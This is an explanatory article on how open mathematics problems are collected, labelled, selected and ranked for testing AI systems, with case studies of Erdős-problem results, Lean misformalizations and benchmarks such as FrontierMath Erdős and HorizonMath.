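# Testing AI on Unsolved Research Problems: How the Problems Are Chosen and Ranked, and How Rankings Mislead

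## What it means to test AI on unsolved problems

Since 2025, mathematicians and AI companies have tested AI systems on unsolved mathematical problems. A test involves collecting problems, choosing some of them, sometimes ranking them by importance, checking the AI systems' solutions, and reporting a solve rate, which is the share of attempted problems whose solutions passed the check.

An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known solution at a stated date. Whether a problem counts as open can depend on both the date and the exact wording. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. The conjecture was open until 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved it by finding arrangements with more such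 pairs than it allows. The result did not settle the broader question of exactly how many pairs are possible, so whether "the unit distance problem" is still open depends on which of the two questions the name refers to.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, consist of questions with known answers. Graders can check a system's answers against the known ones, and wrong answers count against the system. An open problem has no known answer, and a failed attempt may only mean that there was nothing to find. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A counterexample of reasonable size would be easy to check, but mathematicians generally believe the conjecture. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a set of open problems from a research group that tracks AI progress, excludes requests for counterexamples of this kind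 because an AI system's failure to find one would be uninformative.

Evaluators accept these difficulties because they were running out of ordinary questions that AI systems found hard. Epoch AI recounts that high-school mathematics still gave AI systems difficulty in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 they were solving problems that experts had designed for only other top experts to solve. Evaluators also worried about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the answer to a published question in its training data and can reproduce it without deriving anything. If a problem is really open, there is no published full answer to memorise. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), who introduce a test of 68 open Erdős problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, consider it a more fundamental advantage that a success shows directly that AI can advance a research field, which is what people wanted to know.

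Using unsolved problems removes only the crudest form of contamination, though. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that starts with solutions already in print and runs towards recombinations of known techniques that would count as legitimate research if a person did them. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an old method that everyone had missed, and experts can take a long time to work out where a solution lies on this spectrum.

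Another defence against memorisation is to keep the problems secret. The First Proof project uses research problems that its contributors have already solved but never posted online, so every problem is known to have a solution. First Proof (2026) reported that in the October 2026 round the best system answered nine of ten problems correctly, and that every problem was solved by at least one system. Scores this high leave little room to measure further improvement. A correct answer also adds nothing that the problem's contributor did not already know.

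### How fast the problems have fallen

In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started erdosproblems.com to track which of Erdős's questions were still open. AI developers later used it as a ready-made list of targets. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) covers events up to August 2026, and the first three entries below come from that article.

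- 25 December 2025: Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with Liam Price, posted an AI proof of Erdős Problem 333 as the first that a language model had found on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a paper of 1977.
- 4 January 2026: Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, on when certain numbers divide others, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. This time nobody could find an earlier proof.
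- January 2026: a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model over 700 problems that the site listed as open. It solved four and turned up forgotten solutions to nine more.
- Spring 2026: a 23-year-old used ChatGPT to solve Problem 1196, open for 60 years, in just over 80 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026).
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture.
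- 19 July 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions (a conjecture about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses). Adamczewski and Bloom note that he credited its discovery to Claude Fable 5.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had put to an internal model, a count that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examine in detail.
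- 20 November 2026: Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

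A list of open problems now begins to go out of date within weeks. The 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test were all open in August 2026. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). On Bloom's whole site, by comparison, 111 problems went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of those changes only recorded old proofs that had been rediscovered. That is five or six a month from a catalogue that had grown to nearly a thousand problems. At least as many per month were solved from the 68, which Bloom had picked as the most difficult and interesting that remained.

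Once a solution to an open problem is published, the problem becomes an ordinary question with a published answer, and later models may train on that answer. A solve rate on open problems therefore means little without the date the problems were last known to be open and the date the model's training data ended.

### What announced results leave out

Apart from the embarrassment over Problem 333, the timeline is a list of successes, and such a list is poor evidence of how often AI systems succeed. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, made this complaint in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM) in July 2026. In the essay that grew out of the lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) observes that most of the public evidence did not come from controlled conditions, and names four things that announcements tend to hide.

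The first is failure. In the spring, Tao had already described AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's October release shows why the number of failures matters, because the company disclosed how many problems its model attempted. The 372 results look like an unbroken run on their own, but they come to only 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. That is still an extraordinary amount of mathematics for one release.

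Computing time is easy to understate in the same way. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but that average leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. If those also took three hours each, the 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. OpenAI has not said how long the failed attempts ran, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

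Tao's third concern is the amount of human guidance. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that the answer was unknown, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price then gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated the process until it produced something workable. Even when researchers describe their method, it is hard to tell how much of the result belongs to the model, and they usually don't describe it. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs. The amount of help also varies widely. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude and the October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

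Tao's fourth and last point is overlap with earlier literature, which is the contamination problem again. In Google DeepMind's January run on a list of supposedly open problems, nine of the 13 problems it settled already had published solutions.

Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth shortcoming, which is that nobody compares different models on the same problems. The unit distance result came from an unreleased OpenAI model and the Jacobian counterexample from Claude Fable 5. We can't tell from the announcements whether either model could have solved the other's problem, or whether an older model could have solved both if someone had asked it to.

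Their remedy is an ordinary controlled test. The evaluator fixes the problems in advance, gives every model the same budget and no human help, and reports the result on every problem. This deals with everything except contamination, which evaluators have to address through their choice of open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the benefit as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. However, such a test measures only what a system can do alone on a set budget. It would exclude a collaboration like the one behind the Riemann proof, in which an expert guided the work for months.

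### Proofs and opinions

Without an answer key, the evaluator needs another way to decide whether a problem is solved, and the strictest available is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, somebody first writes the statement of the theorem as code, and then a person or an AI system writes the proof as code, drawing on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. A small trusted program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. The kernel does not check whether the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a blog post, gives an example that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural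 numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In a test that accepts either a proof or a disproof, a system could refute it in one line and get credit for solving the problem.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades a solution or compares two items. It might assess whether the argument in a proof holds, or which of two open problems would matter more if solved. This is cheap, and it works where formal proof doesn't, on arguments in ordinary prose and on questions of importance that no proof could settle. It can also save experts' time. The Google DeepMind team used AI models to filter Gemini's candidate solutions in January because it had too few people to read them all. But no proof-checking kernel verifies an LLM judge's verdict. When Epoch AI set up its open problems, it declined to rely on AI grading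 of advanced proofs and chose problems whose solutions an ordinary computer program could test.

When an LLM judge grades a proof, Lean or a careful referee may later show that the grade was wrong. No similar check exists for the opinion that one problem matters more than another, though one can ask more judges, or ask mathematicians, and see how far they agree. A solve rate is therefore based on checked outcomes, and is as reliable as the checking, while an importance ranking is based on judgements. It is easy to confuse the two. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October results include apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, on a list called ProofAtlas that reflects the opinions of AI models. Mathematicians and proof checkers can confirm or reject each of those proofs, but even if all 90 held up, that would not be evidence that the problems belong in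 the top 500.

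## Collecting problems and checking that they are open

Evaluators draw test sets and ranked lists from a problem pool, the full collection of problems that they or others have gathered. Errors in the pool, such as a solved problem labeled "open" or wording that allows a silly answer, carry over into those sets and lists.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reports 12,151 records from 62 collections as of 10 October, enough to show most of these difficulties. About 93% of the records are in mathematics, and most of the rest are in physics and computer science.

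### How a record is made

The team first registered 71 sources, including workshop lists, surveys, prize pages, blogs and Wikipedia articles. Nine of them supplied indexes or references but no problem statements. One of the nine is the Kourovka Notebook, a list of questions in group theory that mathematicians have updated since 1965.

Three of the remaining 62 collections supply 85% of the records: TheoremDB, a public database of problems for machines to work on; the workshop lists of the American Institute of Mathematics; and ICM Conjectures, which gathers conjectures from the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians. Forty-seven of the 62 supply 20 records or fewer each.

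Next the team copies the statement of each problem. The record for Erdős Problem 7 reads: "Is there a distinct covering system all of whose moduli are odd?" A covering system is a finite set of remainder conditions, such as "leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4", where every whole number meets at least one condition. The moduli are the divisors (here 4), and "distinct" means that no two conditions share one. A reader who doesn't know these conventions can't tell what the question is, so a good record also stores some background. Yao and colleagues describe their copied statements as verbatim, but also report that most are summaries or excerpts, and only one record in eight contains the full text of its source.

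The record then needs a source and a date. For Problem 7, it lists the page's address, the date the team imported the page, and the date to which the stated status applies (both dates are 8 September 2026). It also includes a checksum, a short code computed from the file, so that later users can check whether the file has changed.

The next steps are to assign each problem a status, such as "open", and decide what to do with duplicates. The team kept them all to preserve each source's version of a problem. That makes sense for an archive, because differences in wording between sources may matter. But it skews random samples, since a problem with records from three collections is three times as likely to be drawn as a problem with only one.

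Finally, the team attaches a formal statement if one exists. Only 16% of the records have a statement in Lean. Most of these contain the word "sorry", which Lean users write where a proof is missing, as one would expect for an open problem. A bigger concern is that the team didn't run Lean on the statements when it exported the collection, so inclusion in the pool doesn't show that a statement compiles, let alone that it expresses the right problem.

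### Why the totals cannot be compared

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind repository in which every entry is a Lean statement. An early version of the paper reports 2,615 statements, of which 1,029 were open conjectures. The latest version reports 7,559, of which 1,642 are open. The total almost tripled while the number of open conjectures grew by 60%, because contributors mostly added solved problems and small test statements that check that a definition behaves as it should.

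Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems, advertised 57,410 of them on 26 November 2026. Only 3% had a Lean statement.

| Collection | What one entry is | All entries | Entries labelled open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problems site, October 2025 | A numbered problem, sometimes with several questions | 1,105 | 685 |
| OpenFrontiers, October 2026 | A record from one source, duplicates kept | 12,151 | 6,162 |
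| Formal Conjectures, late 2026 | A Lean statement, including variants and tests | 7,559 | 1,642 |
| Left to Solve, November 2026 | A problem or variant, usually without a Lean statement | 59,396 | 57,410 |

On these figures, Left to Solve has 35 times as many open problems as Formal Conjectures. It may not cover 35 times as much unsolved mathematics, because the same problem can count once in one pool and several times in another.

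A pool that lists both a general conjecture and one of its special cases can gain two solved problems from one proof. Firsching and colleagues, whose policy is to state both, use Hadamard matrices as an example. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians know that the matrices exist for every multiple of 4 up to 664, so the first open case is 668. A proof of the general conjecture would also settle size 668, but constructing a single matrix of that size would settle only the special case. Left to Solve likewise has a separate entry for the size 12 case of Erdős Problem 723, which concerns the possible sizes of certain finite geometries, and lists that case among its easiest open problems.

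One entry can also hold several questions. Erdős Problem 1105 has one question about colourings that avoid cycles and another about colourings that avoid paths. If a system answers only one of them, the maintainers have to decide how to label the partial solution.

Some entries are more like single values in a numerical table than conjectures. OpenFrontiers includes 115 records from a repository of mathematical constants, where progress usually means narrowing the range in which a constant is known to lie. Left to Solve has an entry named after a single term, *a*(1), of a sequence in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), whose contributors often note patterns they have observed but not proved. Formal Conjectures has 1,800 statements from the OEIS, but only 190 are open conjectures. Most of the others are supporting statements.

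It is also unclear how many people have tried to prove the conjectures that do appear in the OEIS. Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from these conjectures, acknowledges that the available data don't reliably show how much mathematical interest they have attracted. Yet one contributor's passing observation counts as much toward a pool's total as the Riemann hypothesis does.

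The sizes of these collections can't be added together to get a total, because the collections overlap. OpenFrontiers imports records from both the Erdős site and Formal Conjectures, and 45% of the statements in Formal Conjectures come from Erdős problems. Counts of AI successes overlap too. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers on open problems, notes that its table of results overlaps substantially with existing collections and does not present the table as a definitive count of problems solved.

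### What the label "open" records

OpenFrontiers labels 50.7% of its records "open", 46.0% "unassessed", 2.9% "partially solved", and the few others "solved", "disputed" or "withdrawn". "Open" means the source called the problem open on the stated date. The team didn't check for itself whether anyone had since solved it.

"Unassessed" means that the source doesn't indicate whether the problem is still open. Most of these records come from the American Institute of Mathematics, whose lists contain problems that workshop participants considered unsolved at the time. Some of those problems are certainly still open and others probably aren't. The team cautiously left the unassessed records out of its count of open problems. Including them would have roughly doubled the count, to nearly 12,000.

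TheoremDB, ICM Conjectures and the Erdős site account for 95% of the records labelled "open", so the label is about as reliable as the bookkeeping of those three sources. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) pass on a rule of thumb that "open" on the Erdős site roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

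That is a weak test for problems as scattered as these. Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed questions in many of them, and someone who later answered one may not have known that he had asked it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes a report by Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on Erdős problems that others had already solved. In October 2025, Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to search the literature and found published solutions to ten problems that the site didn't mark as solved, as well as notable partial progress on ten more.

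### What happened when Gemini tried 700 problems

A few weeks later, from 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on the 700 problems then listed as open. The study is the best available evidence on how false labels and loose wording affect a test, because Feng and colleagues published what happened to the answers at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
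| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that human graders could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Of the correct answers: addressed a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Of the correct answers: solution already in the literature | 8 |
| Of the correct answers: apparently new | 5 |

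An evaluator who checked only whether the mathematics was right would have credited Aletheia with 63 solutions. Five remained after the team also checked what Erdős had meant and what was already in print. Three of those five answer just one part of a problem with several parts, and the team's experts thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, explains that the 13 problems "addressed" out of 700 include both new solutions and solutions that Aletheia looked up or rediscovered. It also explains that a website had labelled the 700 problems open, but nobody had confirmed this one by one. For both reasons, 13 out of 700 is not a solve rate, though it is easy to misread as one.

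Most of the 50 misreadings occurred because the team hadn't given Aletheia the explanations on Bloom's site of how it uses certain technical terms. Aletheia often used a different, equally legitimate meaning. For example, mathematicians use "convolution" for more than one way of combining two functions, and a problem can be hard with one meaning and trivial with another. It seems harsh to blame the AI system for this, since copying each problem together with its definitions would probably have prevented many of the misreadings.

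The literature search was the slowest part of the project. At one point the team believed it had nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as its members and outside experts found earlier work. Quanta Magazine later counted four, possibly because an earlier solution to one more problem was found after the paper came out.

Some of the earlier solutions were in places where few people would have looked:

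- A remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question of Erdős's.
- Problem 397 is a variant of an exercise from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Marshall Hall gave a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.
- For Problem 1105, Aletheia mostly cited and summarised a 2005 paper on the cycles and unpublished work on the paths. Bloom's own page for the problem already mentioned the unpublished work.

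Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. They add that this kind of redundancy is rare in human research, and suspect that it is so common here because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention. Their explanation seems right for the problems Gemini could solve in December 2025, but it poorly describes the unit distance conjecture, which well-known mathematicians had failed to settle for 80 years.

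A community wiki on AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which Terence Tao set up soon after the Gemini run, gives a rougher check on the same question. Its editors sort results by how much people contributed and whether comparable work already existed. *From Solvers to Research* counts 57 problems on the wiki by 30 June 2026, when updates stopped, that an AI system worked on without significant human help and for which nobody had identified comparable work. For another 24, someone identified comparable work afterwards. So AI systems working alone seemed at first to have done something new on 81 problems, and about three in ten of these had a precedent.

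That share is approximate, because the wiki mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, and a problem can appear in more than one category. It could also be too low, because editors moved results between categories when they learned of earlier papers, and nobody is adding discoveries made after June.

### Wording that permits a trivial answer

In January, GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 728, but only after people had corrected the question. The problem concerns factorials (*n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). The original wording asked, in effect, whether there are numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, with *a* and *b* each larger than some fixed fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* exceeding *n* by more than a given multiple of log *n*.

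If the fraction is less than 1, one can take *a* = *b* = *n* for any large *n*. Both expressions then equal *n*!·*n*!, so the first divides the second, and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by *n*, which is far more than any fixed multiple of log *n*. The interesting question is whether the first can divide the second when the excess is only about the size of log *n*. The corrected version in Formal Conjectures therefore adds an upper limit on *a* + *b*, which rules out the easy answer.

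A problem list can copy its source exactly and still misstate the intended problem. Aletheia produced a correct and non-trivial solution to Problem 75 as listed, but outside experts then told the team that this wasn't the problem Erdős had in mind. Bloom's site had accurately copied the wording of a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself had made the mistake. He had stated the problem correctly in two other papers, so comparing the sources might have revealed the error.

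A Lean statement fixes one meaning, which at least ensures that every system attempts the same problem. But the person or AI system that writes it can fix the wrong meaning. Firsching and colleagues call an incorrect formal statement a misformalization, and they report that contributors have corrected 291 of them. They sort the errors by origin:

- **Translation (252 cases).** The original statement was accurate and explicit, and the Lean version was wrong. In one case a definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the zero coefficients beyond its highest power, so no polynomial could satisfy it.
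- **Unstated conventions (23 cases).** The original was accurate but left something for experts to fill in. One of Ben Green's published problems, for instance, is about sufficiently large numbers but doesn't say so.
- **Errors in the source (16 cases).** The written problem wasn't the intended one. Problem 728 belongs here.

These are only the errors that people have found and fixed. To estimate how many remain in a given set, the team audited 100 statements it had frozen for a benchmark of mostly solved problems and supporting statements. At least 14 didn't match their sources. Seven were slightly different problems that were no easier than the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker statements are the most likely to give a system credit it hasn't earned, while the unprovable ones lower its score. The rate may be different for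 open problems, which have no known proof to expose a mistake in the statement.

Even a faithful formal statement can have an unwanted shortcut. Yao and colleagues rejected Vaught's conjecture from the benchmark they drew from OpenFrontiers for this reason. The conjecture is that the number of different countable structures satisfying a given set of axioms is never strictly between the number of whole numbers and the number of real numbers. The Lean version expressed this purely as a claim about sizes, so it follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, which is that no such intermediate size exists. A proof that assumes this hypothesis shows nothing about the structures.

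### Statuses that lapse

A problem correctly labelled open can later be solved. When Firsching and colleagues released the first fixed version of their benchmark, they drew 100 statements at random from those labelled open. They have since relabelled 17 as solved. Thirteen of these now have a formal proof, and one follows from a related conjecture that somebody recently solved. The other three already had solutions in the literature that the team hadn't known about.

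Because the sample was random, those three also suggest that roughly 30 of the 1,029 statements then labelled open, or 3%, already had published solutions. With a sample of only 100, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. The estimate also leaves out old solutions that nobody has found yet.

Yao and colleagues had a similar experience with an early version of their benchmark. When they reviewed it, they moved four problems from the open part to the solved part and kept 26 as open. One of the four asks whether the infinite sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … is irrational. A problem's status can also change from solved to open. They had listed a question from the Kourovka Notebook as solved, but removed it when they found that the claimed solution was wrong.

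They also removed one of their solved problems because its answer was already in the literature, and rejected several new candidates that overlapped with problems on the list. Checking 200 problems this far took repeated reviews. For the other records in OpenFrontiers, users have only the source's statement that the problem is open, and the date.

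## Choosing a test set from the pool

Running every AI system on a whole pool of problems would be expensive. Epoch AI allows each system $300 per problem in FrontierMath Erdős. At that rate, one system's attempts at the 6,162 records that OpenFrontiers labels "open" could cost $1.8 million. Evaluators therefore pick a test set, a fixed group of problems that every system in a benchmark attempts.

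Epoch AI says it would ideally take a random sample of all unsolved mathematical problems. But nobody has a complete list, and a computer can check solutions to only some of the problems. A random draw from an existing pool would also include many problems that hardly anyone has worked on. So the test sets in use reflect somebody's judgement of which problems are worth solving, and usually a practical constraint.

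### One expert's choice

For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom went through the 652 problems still open on his site and chose 65. Two of these have several parts in the benchmark, which makes 68 conjectures. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a solution to each problem, positive or negative, had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it, and had to interest many people in the field. One of the chosen problems is the Erdős–Straus conjecture, that for every whole number *n* above 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

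Bloom had no target number in mind and didn't leave out any problem for seeming too hard. He also didn't simply follow the cash prizes that Erdős attached to problems he thought important or difficult. Many of the 65 carry large prizes, but many carry none, and Bloom passed over some open problems with large prizes.

Bloom had previously criticised the use of his site as a benchmark. Its problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance, and how much effort mathematicians have put into them. Many of those that AI systems solved were obscure until the site publicised them, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for a few, including the unit distance conjecture and two famous problems about graphs, which mathematicians had tried to settle in many earlier papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his rough estimate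 that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. The total number of Erdős problems AI has solved is therefore a poor measure of how it does on the important ones.

Fixing the list in advance also guards against hindsight, because a problem can seem easy once an AI system has solved it. Bloom fixed his list before the first run. He warned that some of the problems might have surprisingly simple solutions, and at least one did. GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 74, about colouring infinite graphs, with an elementary argument.

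Bloom calls the selection "very personal and subjective" and says it leans towards his own favourite topics as well as Erdős's. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. ({1, 2, 5, 7} is one, but {1, 2, 3, 4} isn't, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3.) He required that no problem's solution immediately solve another on the list, and these seven meet that requirement. But he says a single new insight into Sidon sets might settle all seven, though that would surprise him. If it did, one idea would raise a system's score by ten percentage points.

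The benchmark makes one deliberate exception to the independence rule. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark needs statements that a system can prove or disprove, so it includes a separate conjecture for each value. Proving any one would disprove the other two, so a single proof could settle 3 of the 68.

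The selection also leaves out every field that didn't interest Erdős, and Epoch AI warns against treating the 68 problems as a sample of mathematics. An evaluator can restrict the field on purpose. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), for example, introduces a benchmark of open problems in algebraic combinatorics alone. A narrow test like this gives specialists more information about their own subject, but a small test set becomes outdated quickly. Researchers published solutions to two of the benchmark's problems while the paper was still in preparation.

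### Nomination and review

Epoch AI's other benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, draws on more people. Working mathematicians propose problems they know from their own research. According to a call for proposals on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel, Epoch AI discusses the details with the mathematician, then offers a paid contract to write up the problem's history, word the prompt for AI systems, fill in a short survey and write a verifier. The verifier is a program that tests whether a proposed object, such as a graph or a polynomial, meets the problem's conditions, and it must run in under an hour on a typical laptop.

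An editorial board of three mathematicians, Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, then reviews the proposals. The benchmark started with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI sorts them into four tiers of notability:

- **Moderately interesting.** Someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions but isn't a priority for any large research programme.
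- **Solid result.** A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work dealt with problems of this calibre, but few people outside the subfield would pay attention.
- **Major advance.** A typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory would take notice, and would probably make time to understand the outline of the solution. The pilot's example was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries, called M₂₃.
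- **Breakthrough.** A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about the result, and it might be among the best of the year in all of mathematics. The pilot's example was an algorithm for deciding whether one can untie a knot by passing the string through itself just once.

Every tier except the lowest is a prediction of how mathematicians would react to a solution, not a measure of how hard the problem is. A very hard problem can interest almost nobody, and an important one may turn out to have an easy solution.

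The reviewers chose the lower tier when they were unsure, because Epoch AI thought it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after somebody had solved it. According to the benchmark's change log, Epoch AI still had to remove a problem in March 2026 after concluding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right, and AI had already generated one by then. In July it removed another, about hypergraphs, that in hindsight fell short of the lowest tier. Both decisions may well have been correct, but evaluators are more likely to recheck a problem that AI has solved than one that is still open. If they recheck only the solved ones, the remaining record will understate what AI has done.

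For the pilot, contributors also estimated how hard each problem was for people. They gave the number of mathematicians who had seriously attempted it, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the mathematician best suited to the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it. These answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

The contributors generally stressed that their time estimates might be "no better than noise", and there is little to check them against, since nobody has solved the problems. Epoch AI thinks that a range this wide is still somewhat informative, which seems reasonable, because even the closest ends of the shortest and longest estimates, four weeks and three years, differ by a factor of nearly 40. The estimates can probably separate the easiest problems from the hardest, but they are a poor guide to which of two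 problems in the middle is harder.

Having several people review the problems doesn't produce agreement about their importance either. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Litt says he doesn't care for some of the problems but is willing to defer to specialists. Bloom expects every mathematician to wonder why at least one problem is on the list, and thinks the board has done well if each also finds others that obviously belong there.

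### What a program can check

Each nominated problem must also have a concrete answer that a verifier can test, which rules out far more of mathematics than the board's taste does. One problem, for example, was to construct a Hadamard matrix of size 668, which is hard to find but takes a computer only moments to check. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

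Most open problems instead ask for a proof that something holds in every case, and no short program can confirm that. Romik gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. A disproof would still fit the format, because a program could check a counterexample.

Contributors can sometimes get around the restriction. If a problem calls for a construction that works for every whole number, they can ask for an algorithm and have the verifier run it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Success is strong evidence of a general solution, though not a proof. Epoch AI says that the problems still lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially good at such problems.

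Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, apply a similar restriction to HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems from mathematics and mathematical physics. It accepts three kinds of answer:

- **An exact formula for a number known only approximately.** One problem gives an integral from a physics calculation, worth about 1.77425, and asks for a finite expression built from standard constants and functions. These problems are the most common.
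- **An improvement on a published record**, such as a denser packing, where nobody has proved that the record is the best possible.
- **An object that nobody has found**, such as a Hadamard matrix of a new size.

The problems had to come from the research literature and resist standard algorithms. AI agents with web search compiled a long initial list, and human experts cut it down. This was much cheaper than commissioning each problem, but the experts could choose only from what the agents had found.

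Wang and colleagues also assigned each problem a level from 0 to 3. Level 0 problems are already solved and are included for calibration, so a solve rate on open problems has to exclude them. Level 1 problems are probably within reach of known techniques, level 2 problems need significant new insights, and solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. They describe the levels as a guide, not an objective measure.

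Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a looser requirement for *OpenProblemBench* so they could include problems that call for a proof. They started with candidate questions from a database of claims extracted from scientific papers, then read the source papers and later literature to see whether each question was still open. They kept 82 questions, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. They favoured questions where a reader can check a solution comparatively clearly, for instance by inspecting the decisive steps of a proof or repeating a calculation. Language models, rather than verifiers, then judge the answers. This lets the benchmark include Goldbach's conjecture, which Epoch AI had to leave out, but no score on it is a measured result until experts or a proof checker confirm the score.

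The preference for clear checks also favoured broad, long-standing conjectures in mathematics, while many of the physics problems ask for an extension of one particular construction. One of the judges credited GPT-6 Astra with 1 of the 46 mathematics problems and 8 of the 36 in physics. Li and colleagues attribute this gap at least as much to the choice of problems as to the model's ability, so it doesn't establish that the model is better at physics.

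Lean proofs avoid both the verifier's restriction and the reliance on LLM judges, but they limit FrontierMath Erdős to problems that someone can state using Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Proofs can also be much longer in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't yet contain. Epoch AI chose verifiers for its other benchmark partly to test mathematical ability separately from skill at writing Lean.

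### Testing whatever is available

The easiest way to choose a test set is to use every problem already in a suitable form. Google DeepMind did this in its December 2025 run on the 700 Erdős problems labelled open. For a study announced in May 2026, another DeepMind team used the 353 statements from open Erdős problems that contributors to Formal Conjectures had written in Lean by then.

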